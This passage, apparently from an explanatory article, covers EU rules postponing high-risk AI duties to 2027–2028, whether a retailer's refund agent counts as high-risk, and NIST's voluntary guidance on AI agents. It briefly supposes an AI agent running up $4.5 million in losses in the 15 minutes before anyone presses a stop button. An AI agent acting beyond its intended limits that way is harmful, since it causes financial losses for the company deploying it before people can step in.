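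These duties don't apply yet because the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them. The regulation took effect on July 27, 2026, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The duties will apply from December 2, 2027 to stand-alone high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, education, credit assessment and law enforcement, and from August 2, 2028 to AI in products that already fall under EU safety law.

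The shop's refund agent probably isn't high-risk, because none of the listed uses covers refunds. ESMA notes that AI trading isn't currently classed as high-risk either. Even for high-risk systems, the articles on logging and stopping don't require a quota, a progress cap or an automatic breaker. A company could provide the required stop button and still lose $4.5 million in the 15 minutes before anyone pressed it.

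In the US, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) writes security guidance that is voluntary for private companies. In August 2025, it proposed adapting its general catalogue of security controls to AI, with separate versions for single agents and for groups of agents. In February 2026, it launched an initiative on standards for AI agents, covering security, identity and how agents connect to other systems. Both were starting points and set no thresholds for spending or for stopping an agent, so a company that wants its limits audited still has to choose the numbers itself.
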